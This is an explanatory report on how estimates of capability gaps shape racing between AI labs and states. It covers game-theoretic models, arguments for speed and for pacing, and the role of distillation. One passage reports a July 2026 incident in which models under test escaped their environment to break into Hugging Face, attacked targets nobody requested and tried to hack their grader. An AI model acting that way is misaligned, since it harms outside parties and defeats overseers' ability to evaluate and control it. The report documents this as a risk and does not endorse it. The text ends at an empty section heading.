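# How forecast capability gaps shape racing between AI labs and states

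## What a capability gap is and how it enters the decision to race

AI companies compete to build the most capable systems, and the United States and China compete through these companies. Both the companies and the governments often justify their speed by estimating how far ahead or behind they are. In September 2026, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, proposed that American developers slow down so that safety work can keep up, but by no more than their lead over China (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). How much can a leader slow down before a rival passes it?

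### The terms

A capability gap is the difference in capability between two competitors' best AI systems. The competitor ahead is the leader, and the one behind is the laggard. The gap is called the leader's lead or the laggard's lag. The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems at a given time.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a development speed between zero and one at every moment. A firm's capability is the running total of its past speeds, the frontier is the higher of the two capabilities, and the gap is the difference between them. Suppose the leader is six months of full-speed work ahead and drops to half speed while the laggard continues at full speed. The gap shrinks by half a month every month, so the laggard catches up after a year. If the leader drops to three-quarters speed instead, the laggard needs two years.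 In both cases, the leader can delay its own progress by a total of six months, the size of its lead, before the laggard catches up.

The calculation assumes that the laggard's speed does not depend on the leader's, which is doubtful. Laggards can progress faster by following a leader, which is called drafting. One way they do this is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a slowdown in American labs would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. If that is right, a six-month lead allows the leader more than six months of delay before the laggard catches up.

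People state gaps in months, test scores or compute (the chips and processing capacity used to train, test and run AI systems), and no fixed rate converts one into another. A lag in months usually means the time since the leader had a system as good as the laggard's current one, so the same difference in test scores comes to fewer months when the leader has been improving faster. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead over China at a few months in research and development but several years in compute. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks of any claimed lead which capabilities it covers, how large it is and how long it will last.

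Racing means developing or deploying faster than one would without a rival, and less safely as a result. A company with no competitor that hurries for revenue is not racing in this sense. Fudenberg and Koh use the word more loosely, to mean developing at top speed. Pacing means deliberately developing more slowly than one could, without stopping altogether, which would be a pause. Advocates of pacing differ on what should slow. Parrack means slowing research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute labs spend on it, while deployment continues. AI Futures Project means delaying the date when systems above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. A lab could respect a compute cap and still reach that level early if its researchers found better algorithms.

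### Measurement, forecast and belief

"The US is six months ahead" can be three quite different claims.

A stated capability gap can be a measurement of the present one, made by running the same tests on both sides' released systems or by counting chips. Other people can repeat such a measurement. Even a flawless comparison of released systems lags behind the actual gap, because labs also use internal models that they have not released. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival observes a firm's internal capability only after a fixed delay.

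A capability gap can be a forecast, such as a claim that the lead will still be six months next year or in 2028. A forecast requires assumptions about how fast each side will advance and what governments will do to change that. For example, Anthropic has published two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028. Both start from a present American lead in compute, and the outcome depends on whether American policy preserves it. Anyone deciding whether to slow down needs a forecast more than a measurement of the current gap, because the slowdown would take effect over the coming months and years.

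An estimate of the gap can also include a belief about what the rival is hiding. Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, says people in Washington accept that Chinese models trail on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), but then ask whether the benchmarks miss something or whether China has a secret advantage that will soon matter. Intelligence about the rival, inspections, or time might settle that worry, but another benchmark will not, because the worry is about what benchmarks leave out.

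### Labs and states

The gap between two labs also differs from the gap between two states, even when the same systems are involved. A state's lead is normally the lead of its best lab over the other state's best lab. Say two American labs are a month apart, and the leading Chinese lab is six months behind the first. If the first American lab slows down alone, it loses its lead at home after a month's delay, while the American lead over China shrinks only to five months. If both American labs slow down together, they can delay for about five or six months before the Chinese lab catches up. The first lab's immediate reason to race is therefore its domestic competitor, even if it cites China.

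*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) describes races between companies alone, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. A race between states often requires a government to nationalize AI development, because the companies hold the research advantage. States also compete to spread AI through their economies and armed forces. A country may gain more from this than from building the best model, in which case the gap between the best models leaves out much of what its government cares about.

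### Why a lead could be worth a risk

Racing is tempting because developers face a safety-performance trade-off between making a system safer and making it arrive sooner or work better. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this trade-off. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between zero and one. Its score is capability minus safety, the highest score wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team with capability 0.6 and a safety level of 1 scores −0.4. A rival with capability 0.5 can overcome the 0.1 gap by cutting its safety level to 0.8, which gives it a winning score of −0.3 but exposes everyone to a one-in-five chance of disaster.

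How much anyone would give up for a lead depends on what the lead brings. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives two conditions for a military advantage of this kind to come from superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. The gain in military capability would have to be abrupt, because other states could keep rough parity through a gradual one with their own projects. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, so that a nuclear power could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. A lead of months might be decisive if both conditions hold, but otherwise it is probably worth something closer to months of better products and weapons.

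### Two games

Game theorists use a table of payoffs to describe the choice between racing and holding back. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple model in which each side either builds superintelligence or refrains. The winner of a race gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets −1. If neither side builds, both get 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. A side that builds superintelligence may also lose control of it, which has a payoff of −9 in the essay's main example.

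Suppose both sides put the chance of disaster at 5 percent. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the side named on the left.

| | Other side holds back | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0, 0 | −1.4, 0.5 |
| **Race** | 0.5, −1.4 | −0.45, −0.45 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other side holds back, racing yields 0.5 and holding back yields 0. If the other side races, racing yields −0.45 and holding back yields −1.4. Each side therefore races whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if both had held back.

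At a 20 percent chance of disaster, with everything else unchanged, the table becomes:

| | Other side holds back | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1.0 |
| **Race** | −1.0, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

Each side still does better to race if the other races, but it now does better to hold back if the other holds back. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both sides prefer the first, but neither is confident that the other will hold back. With these payoffs, each side should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 44 percent likely to do the same. With Katzke and Futerman's own illustrative payoffs (10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual racing, 2 for racing alone, 0 for holding back alone), the threshold falls to 11 percent, which is why they think an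 agreement could survive imperfect verification.

Writers on AI competition have modeled it as both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus a weighted share of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone becomes less secure. If the weight is one, security equals the capability gap, and a prisoner's dilemma follows almost by definition. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) also starts from a prisoner's dilemma, between the United States and China. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argue in Fortune (2026) that the competition looks more like a stag hunt, where part of the danger is that each side overestimates the threat from the other.

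### How a belief about the gap changes the game

In the LessWrong model, the switch between games comes at a 10 percent chance of disaster, regardless of the odds of winning a race. Those odds don't affect the switch because the temptation is to build while the other side refrains, and a side that builds alone is sure to come first even if it starts behind. A lead matters only when the perceived danger is very low. For example, a side that put its odds of winning at 70 percent would prefer a race to mutual restraint if it also put the chance of disaster below about 4 percent.

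The gap matters far more if a state that holds back can still win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either race, accepting a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if they win, or give safety full priority. The paper calls the second choice a pause, but in the model a pausing state is only slower and can still win. Each side's chances depend on the gap, measured on a scale that starts at zero for parity. Suppose a safe loss is worth nothing, catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, and a small advantage shifts the odds considerably (an uncertainty parameter of 0.1). Three sizes of gap then produce three different situations.

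When the gap is zero and both sides hold back, each has an even chance of winning. Racing alone would raise a side's chance to 82 percent, but the risk of catastrophe lowers the value of a win from 1 to 0.55, so racing alone is worth 0.45, compared with 0.50 for holding back. The two sides are therefore in an assurance game, in which each holds back if it expects the other to.

A gap of 0.05 is enough to make mutual restraint unstable. The laggard's chance of winning is 38 percent if both sides hold back and 73 percent if it races alone, which makes racing alone worth slightly more to it than mutual restraint (0.40 against 0.38). The laggard races whatever the leader does, and the leader's best reply is to race as well, so the only stable outcome is that both race.

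At a gap of 0.3, the leader can hold back even if the laggard races, because it still wins 82 percent of the time. The laggard would have about a 5 percent chance of winning if it also held back, so it races.

Only the gap differs between these cases. So two states that are level could race because one believes it is slightly behind and the other, knowing this, expects it to race. In *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of their own model, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager argue more generally that actors who wrongly think they are behind may start a dangerous race, although actors who learn that they are close may start one too.

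The example's result depends on the numbers chosen. If the loss from catastrophe is 2.5 times the value of a safe win, rather than twice, the game is still an assurance game at a gap of 0.05. Nobody knows how to convert a gap of 0.05 into months. But the mechanism carries over to real decisions. A gap changes what each side stands to gain from restraint, and a belief about the gap has the same effect on behavior whether or not it is true.

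### Four positions

People take four main positions on what a lead or a lag justifies. Some think a small lead is a reason to go faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, warned in 2024 that being months behind could mean being left behind permanently, and President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Amodei and Parrack think the leader should slow down, but only as much as its lead allows. Katzke and Futerman favor restraint whatever the size of the lead, because they think the race would endanger its winner too. Qian and Bauschard doubt that the size of the lead is much of a guide, because people infer it from the wrong things or cannot say what the lead is in.

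They disagree first over whether a lead of months can become a decisive strategic advantage. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on it, while Katzke and Futerman grant it only to argue that the same assumption makes racing reckless. They also disagree over how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, which decides the game in the tables above. Amodei's limit raises a question that the others can mostly leave aside: whether anyone can measure and forecast the lead well enough to know how much of it they can use. Any agreement to hold back also depends on whether each side could detect the other's hidden progress in time to respond. Katzke and Futerman expect that it could, because a superintelligence project would need data centers too large to conceal. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint becomes harder to sustain the longer internal progress stays hidden.

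## The case for going faster while the lead is small

People who want to go faster because the lead is small reason roughly as follows:

1. The first country to have very advanced AI will gain a lasting advantage over all the others.
2. The rival will not stop, whatever the leader does.
3. The leader is only months ahead, so any delay may hand the advantage to the rival.
4. Speed is therefore the safer choice, even though it leaves less time for safety work.

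The fourth step follows from the first three only if hurrying removes more danger than it adds.

### The premises and their defenders

Aschenbrenner defends the first premise in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He notes that in the Gulf War, an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was. Such a lead might even make it possible to find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines and missile launchers.

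He is more tentative about shorter leads, and other writers doubt his claim. He writes that a lead of only months could plausibly be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and go from roughly human level to far beyond it within months.

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", and even the large American defense budget would not protect the country, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He also told a House committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Trump expressed the same premise when he said "whoever wins AI wins".

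David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", has instead defined winning by market share. In 2025 he said that America would have won if 80 percent of the world used its AI technology in five years, and lost if the Chinese company Huawei had that share, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. A country can win back market share more easily than it can recover from military domination. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a related point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. They argue that if AGI does not bring a decisive strategic advantage, losing the race is much less frightening, because the losers may catch up.

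Sacks supported the second premise when he told CBS News in September 2026 that China would "race ahead" if America paused all development (Asianet Newsable, *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*). Aschenbrenner gives two reasons to think that China could. It had built roughly as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and weak security at American labs would let it steal their algorithms or finished models. He also expects any early treaty to fail. If a few months' lead is decisive, either side could secretly break the agreement and win before the other caught up, and each would fear that the other was about to do so.

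In June 2026, Sacks put a number on the third premise. He said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead", so "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He was arguing against a regulator that would approve AI systems the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. A six-month approval delay for every American model could use up most or all of such a lead. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *An open letter to David Sacks* that overregulation is not why China has been closing the gap. If Marcus is right, removing existing rules would do little to restore the lead, though new ones could still slow American labs, as Sacks fears.

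### How much risk is a better chance of winning worth?

Suppose a country values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If its rival wins safely, the country gets 1 − η. Here η (eta) is the country's loss from coming second, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At η = 0 the country does not care who wins, and at η = 1 it considers a safe victory by its rival as bad as a disaster.

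Now let η be 0.5, and suppose that racing raises the country's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8. As long as there is no disaster, the two choices have these values:

- Holding back: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8
- Racing: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

The expected value of each choice is its value without a disaster multiplied by the chance of avoiding one. Racing comes out ahead only if it lowers that chance by less than about 11 percent of its former value (1 − 0.8/0.9).

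Under that limit, if the chance of avoiding disaster is 95 percent without racing, the country should race even if this lowers it to 85 percent, which triples the chance of disaster from 5 to 15 percent. The table shows how the limit changes with η, using the same odds of winning.

| Loss from coming second (η) | Value of holding back, if no disaster | Value of racing, if no disaster | Largest acceptable fall in the chance of avoiding disaster | Highest acceptable chance of disaster, if it starts at 5% |
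|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 11% | 16% |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 18% | 22% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 25% | 29% |

Bessent's remarks, taken literally, imply an η close to 1. That is hard to defend if "disaster" means human extinction, since people would survive a Chinese victory and could hope for something better later. Aschenbrenner answers that things might never improve. Past dictatorships ended, but a government with perfectly obedient robot police and soldiers would no longer have to fear coups or revolts.

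Others defend speed because they put the chance of disaster near zero. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He wrote that the greatest risk of AI is that China dominates it and the West does not, and that big AI companies should be free to build "as fast and aggressively as they can". When reporters asked Trump in September 2026 whether he worried about human extinction, he said he did not, according to Mason (2026), in *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*. If racing adds no risk of disaster and improves the odds of winning at all, it is worthwhile at any η above zero.

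Someone who takes disaster seriously could still argue that racing adds little to the danger. Safety researchers may need the most advanced systems, both to study and as assistants, so slower development would also slow their work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report this argument, although they oppose racing. Trump has also suggested that winning would help address the risks, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). For example, the winner might impose safety rules on everyone else, as Aschenbrenner wants the United States to do.

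A small lead is a better reason to hurry than a large one, because speed changes the odds of winning most when the competitors are close. Suppose a country is so far ahead that it has a 95 percent chance of winning without racing and a 99 percent chance if it races. With η at 0.5, it should accept only a 2 percent fall in the chance of avoiding disaster in exchange for racing, rather than 11 percent.

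But the calculation also assumes that the rival's speed stays the same. The second premise is only that the rival will not stop, so it might still speed up in response. If it did, and the odds went back to 0.6, the leader would have taken on more risk and gained nothing.

### The same argument between companies

An AI company can reason the same way about its competitors and conclude that if it slows down, a less careful lab will take its place. On this argument, coming second is bad mainly because the winner's system is more likely to cause a disaster.

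Suppose a careful lab has a 30 percent chance of building the first very advanced system, and that its system would be 90 percent likely to be safe. If another lab got there first, its system would be 70 percent likely to be safe. The overall chance of a safe outcome is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 76 percent. If racing raises the careful lab's chance of being first to 40 percent, the overall chance improves even if the lab cuts some corners, as long as its own system remains more than 85 percent likely to be safe.

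But this benefit is easily lost. If the other labs hurry in response, and the probability that their systems are safe drops from 70 to 65 percent, the overall chance of a safe outcome falls to 75 percent. That is worse than before, even if the careful lab cuts no corners. Any lab that considers itself more careful than the rest can also make this argument. If several do, they will all speed up, each believing it is protecting the world from the others.

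Companies also use the national argument. Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. OpenAI has argued against some regulations, such as rules on the use of copyrighted material, saying they would hurt the United States in its race with China. A rule that binds every American lab equally doesn't make any of them fall behind the others, so only the American lead over China is at stake.

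### Would any estimate count against racing?

If the reason to hurry is that the lead is small, a larger lead should weaken the case. But Sacks and Trump opposed slowing down throughout, even as their estimates of the American lead in AI models grew. Sacks put it at three to six months in 2025 and at six to nine months in June 2026. In September, Trump put it at about a year, which he said was "considered a lot". A few days later he wrote that the United States was leading every other country "by a lot", and added, "Don’t kill the Golden Goose!" (Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'* quotes the posts). Whether or not these figures are accurate, the longest is at least twice the shortest.

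Being behind can also be a reason to go faster. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a slowdown would be a strategic error for the United States because China already leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

These are different people talking about different things, and each view may be consistent on its own. Trump's certainly can be, since someone who sees no danger in speed has no reason to give up any of a lead, however long. But then his conclusion doesn't depend on his estimate of the gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction of the case for racing doesn't include an estimate at all. It assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that it gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that others are racing or will race. These assumptions could all be true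 whether the lead is two months or two years.

Sacks has given a condition for stopping that depends on control, not on the size of the lead. In September he said of AI companies, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." A company that followed this advice would have to stop when it lost confidence in its control of a system, even if China was one month behind.

Aschenbrenner gives the best reply because he says what size of lead would change his advice. With a two-month lead, he writes, the United States would have no margin for safety and would almost certainly race through the intelligence explosion. With two years, it could use part of the lead for safety, for example by delaying for six months at a critical moment or moving a large share of its compute to safety research. Once it was clear that America would win, it could also offer China the benefits of superintelligence and a promise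 not to interfere, in return for accepting limits on dangerous technology. On this view, a country hurries while delay would add little safety so that it has enough of a lead to slow down when delay would add much more.

This argument is much better than the slogans, but it supports less speed than its defenders might want. A six-month delay would use up all of the lead at the low end of Sacks's 2026 estimate, two-thirds of it at the high end, and half of the one-year lead Trump estimates. If Trump is right and China does not speed up in the meantime, the United States could delay for six months and still be six months ahead. On the assumption behind this argument, that a lead of months is decisive, that should be enough to win.

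Speed also doesn't necessarily build a lead. Aschenbrenner himself warns that without much better security, China will steal what American labs discover. In September 2026, American security agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) from American frontier models. If laggards are using the leader's models to catch up, a faster leader speeds them up too. Locking down the labs, as Aschenbrenner urges, and keeping advanced chips from rivals, as Bessent does, could lengthen the lead without cutting safety work.

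Aschenbrenner's plan also requires a time to stop building the lead and use it to slow down. He sets that time at the intelligence explosion, when AI systems are improving AI. Amodei cited this process, also called recursive self-improvement, as a reason for his proposed slowdown, which Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that their companies build most of the frontier models with which the United States is racing China. The three executives are therefore well placed to see when to slow down, but they also have an interest in the decision. Andreessen warned in 2023 that AI executives who ask for restrictions may be hoping for rules that shut out new competitors. Defenders of speed who accept Aschenbrenner's plan can distrust the executives for that reason, but they still have to say what evidence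 would show that it was time to slow down.

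## The case for slowing down within the limits of the lead

Amodei thinks the time to slow down came in the summer of 2026. He saw little point in the pause others proposed in 2023, because researchers could learn too little from that year's models, which could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone. He compares using them to study alignment (whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, and two developments convinced him that researchers need more time to do it.

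One was recursive self-improvement. He writes that it has drastically sped up AI progress since about that summer, and he fears that AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand and control the results.

The other was a break-in in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing models on hacking problems when the models used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They had apparently inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned and more capable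 swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

### Three steps and a limit

The first of three steps in Amodei's plan is for each frontier company to give independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman then promised OpenAI would let in evaluators too.

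In the second step, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. In the third step, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. These might range from a ban on certain dangerous uses of AI to a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, according to Kumari. Amodei expects that a broad agreement to slow AI development would be much harder, because each side would have so much to gain by cheating.

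Without such an agreement, he argues, if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Bauschard quotes his two reasons for fearing this. Chinese projects would take risks with alignment that American companies are trying to avoid, and even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

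Since the lead limits the slowdown, Amodei also wants the lead to be "as large as possible" (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). He would restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop smuggling and remote access to data centers, and protect models from theft. He thinks these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years. His company, Anthropic, argues that similar measures, closing the loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

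### The letter, the sequel and the critics

Two months before the essay, Amodei had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. It said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and it called for a way for all of them to slow down together. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it did not propose a limit based on the lead.

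The signatories disagreed about how useful those tools would be. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the tools before the government got involved. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI itself endorsed the possibility of pacing.

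In November, Amodei outlined a possible American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and provide for pacing the frontier more generally. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers people who say China makes any slowdown impossible by arguing that America has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks the safety standards Anthropic hopes others will copy are far too low.

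In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, an American policy research group, proposes a narrower kind of pacing. It suggests setting thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks. If a lab crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move chips and researchers from that work into safety research or new applications. AI might still improve much faster than it does now. This kind of pacing could leave the American lead intact, because the lead depends on how fast American labs move compared with Chinese ones, not on whether they move as fast as they can.

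In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for everyone to slow down when his company was ahead of its American competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Amodei writes that coordination would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would let the leading company keep its lead. This is a good reason to write the limits into law and have outsiders check compliance, but it isn't evidence about whether the American lead is long enough to allow a slowdown.

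### How long a lead lasts

If the leader moves at a fraction *v* of the rival's speed, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(1 − *v*) months. The table uses a lead of seven months, the average Chinese lag that the research group Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

| Leader's speed, as a share of the rival's | How long the lead lasts | Leader's progress in that time | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70 months | 63 months | 7 months |
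| 75% | 28 months | 21 months | 7 months |
| 50% | 14 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| 0% | 7 months | none | 7 months |

The fixed delay of seven months is a problem for Amodei, who hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Suppose the United States would reach those levels in 12 months at full speed. At half speed it would take 24 months, which is the extra year he wants, but China would take the lead after 14 months. To reach those levels no later than China, the United States would have to do so within 19 months, so it could slow to about 63 percent of full speed and would gain seven months.

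The formula also requires a different measure of the lead from the usual one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The commonly quoted seven months is backward-looking, meaning it measures how long ago American models reached China's current level. A leader deciding how long it can slow down needs the forward-looking gap, which is how long China will take to reach today's American level. That might be longer than seven months because China has fewer chips, or shorter if it copies American models.

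China's speed could also change. If the United States slowed to half speed and China responded by going 25 percent faster, a seven-month lead would last only about nine months, and the United States would gain less than five months. But China might instead slow down, because its labs would have less to copy. Whether Amodei can get his extra year depends largely on how much Chinese progress comes from following American labs.

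### What following is worth

A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, compares Chinese labs to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind a leader, a practice called drafting. Distillation is the best-known kind of drafting, but a laggard can also adopt techniques that a leader has already shown to work, learn from published research or steal secrets. It can also save money by waiting, because leading labs pay a premium for new training data and practice environments, and sellers often offer the same material to others for far less a few months later.

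Distillation works because finding a good solution is harder than learning from one. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American labs now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. A laggard can train directly on the successful answers. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. A developer can also target particular skills by choosing which questions to put to the stronger model (CNAS, 2026). Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

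ChinaTalk relies on an IFP estimate of what this is worth, which has three parts:

- The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad.
- Judging by how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, an advantage of that size should produce a lead of about 13 months.
- Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China. IFP based this figure on limited evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments.

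That leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to the measured seven. ChinaTalk's analyst thinks drafting as a whole is worth a bit more than distillation alone. The analyst also adds about two months to the measured lead, because American labs often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington similarly estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

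The close match with the measured lead is weaker support than it looks, because it depends on which compute ratio one uses. A sixteenfold ratio is four doublings, so IFP's conversion makes each doubling equal to a little over three months. Parrack compares individual labs instead and estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. The same conversion would turn that ratio into a lead of about six months. Compute alone would then explain nearly all of the measured lead, leaving very little for distillation to explain.

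Some people who build models do think distillation is worth less. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, says that distilled data is mostly a starting point and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning, which Chinese labs must do themselves. It also suggests that Chinese experts could write similar training data, and that labs distill because it is cheaper. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that distillation can help a lab catch up in a targeted area, but that the campaigns Anthropic has described likely had very mixed effects.

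The gap may also be small because Chinese labs have learned to do more with fewer chips. ChinaTalk's analyst doubts that this explains much, because labs with more compute can run more experiments and should therefore find more efficiency improvements. Ideas also spread without distillation. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a leading system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. A Chinese lab that lost access to American models could still copy ideas this way.

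### What happens to the follower when the leader slows

If IFP is right, a slowdown would use up less of the lead than the table indicates. Suppose distillation always closes half of the gap that compute alone would produce. When the United States drops to half speed, China drops to three-quarters speed, because half of its progress depends on how far ahead the American models are. A lead of 6.5 months would then shrink by a quarter of a month each month and last 26 months. This would give the United States 13 months of delay, just over the minimum that Amodei wants.

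Thirteen months is also the lead IFP expects from compute alone. As American progress slows, China has less to copy and has to close the remaining gap by itself. The possible delay is therefore roughly the measured lead plus the time China saves by copying. If the skeptics are right and copying saves only a month or two, the United States can gain eight or nine months, not 13.

#### Limiting compute

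ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. One restricts labs' resources, for example by capping their compute or limiting how much AI research they automate. This would shorten the lead less than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. Using IFP's conversion, halving American compute would reduce the advantage from 16-fold to eightfold and the resulting lead from 13 months to just under ten. If distillation still erased half of that lead, the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to about five. If it still erased 6.5 months, about three months would remain.

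A leader that halved its chips would lose ground once and then hold its remaining lead as long as its compute kept growing as fast as its rival's, whereas a leader at half speed would keep losing ground until its lead was gone. The condition about growth matters a lot, because a cap at a fixed amount of compute would let China narrow the gap in compute every year. Running fewer experiments might also slow the leader's discovery of better methods. ChinaTalk's analyst expects restrictions of this kind to use up only part of the lead.

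#### Delaying releases

The other option is to let labs keep building new models but delay each release longer for safety tests. A laggard can't distill a model it can't use, so the delay slows the laggard too.

Suppose the best Chinese model is seven months behind the best released American model and nine months behind the best internal one, in line with ChinaTalk's estimates. Suppose American labs then delay every release by another six months. If Chinese progress depends entirely on released American models, China falls to 15 months behind the best internal model. If it doesn't depend on them at all, China stays nine months behind the best internal model and is only one month behind the newest release. If Chinese progress slows by half the length of the delay, China ends up 12 months behind the best internal model and four months behind the newest release.

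In the last case, China would seem to be catching up on every public test while it was falling further behind. Officials who follow public rankings might then demand an end to the policy that was protecting the lead.

ChinaTalk acknowledges that longer holds are not pacing, because the labs' internal progress continues at full speed. They would do little about either of Amodei's worries, since recursive self-improvement happens inside the labs and one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in had not been released. Delays would also cost American labs revenue, although ChinaTalk's analyst doubts that much of it would go to Chinese companies. It makes more sense to add longer holds to limits on compute than to replace those limits with them.

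#### Hiding the reasoning

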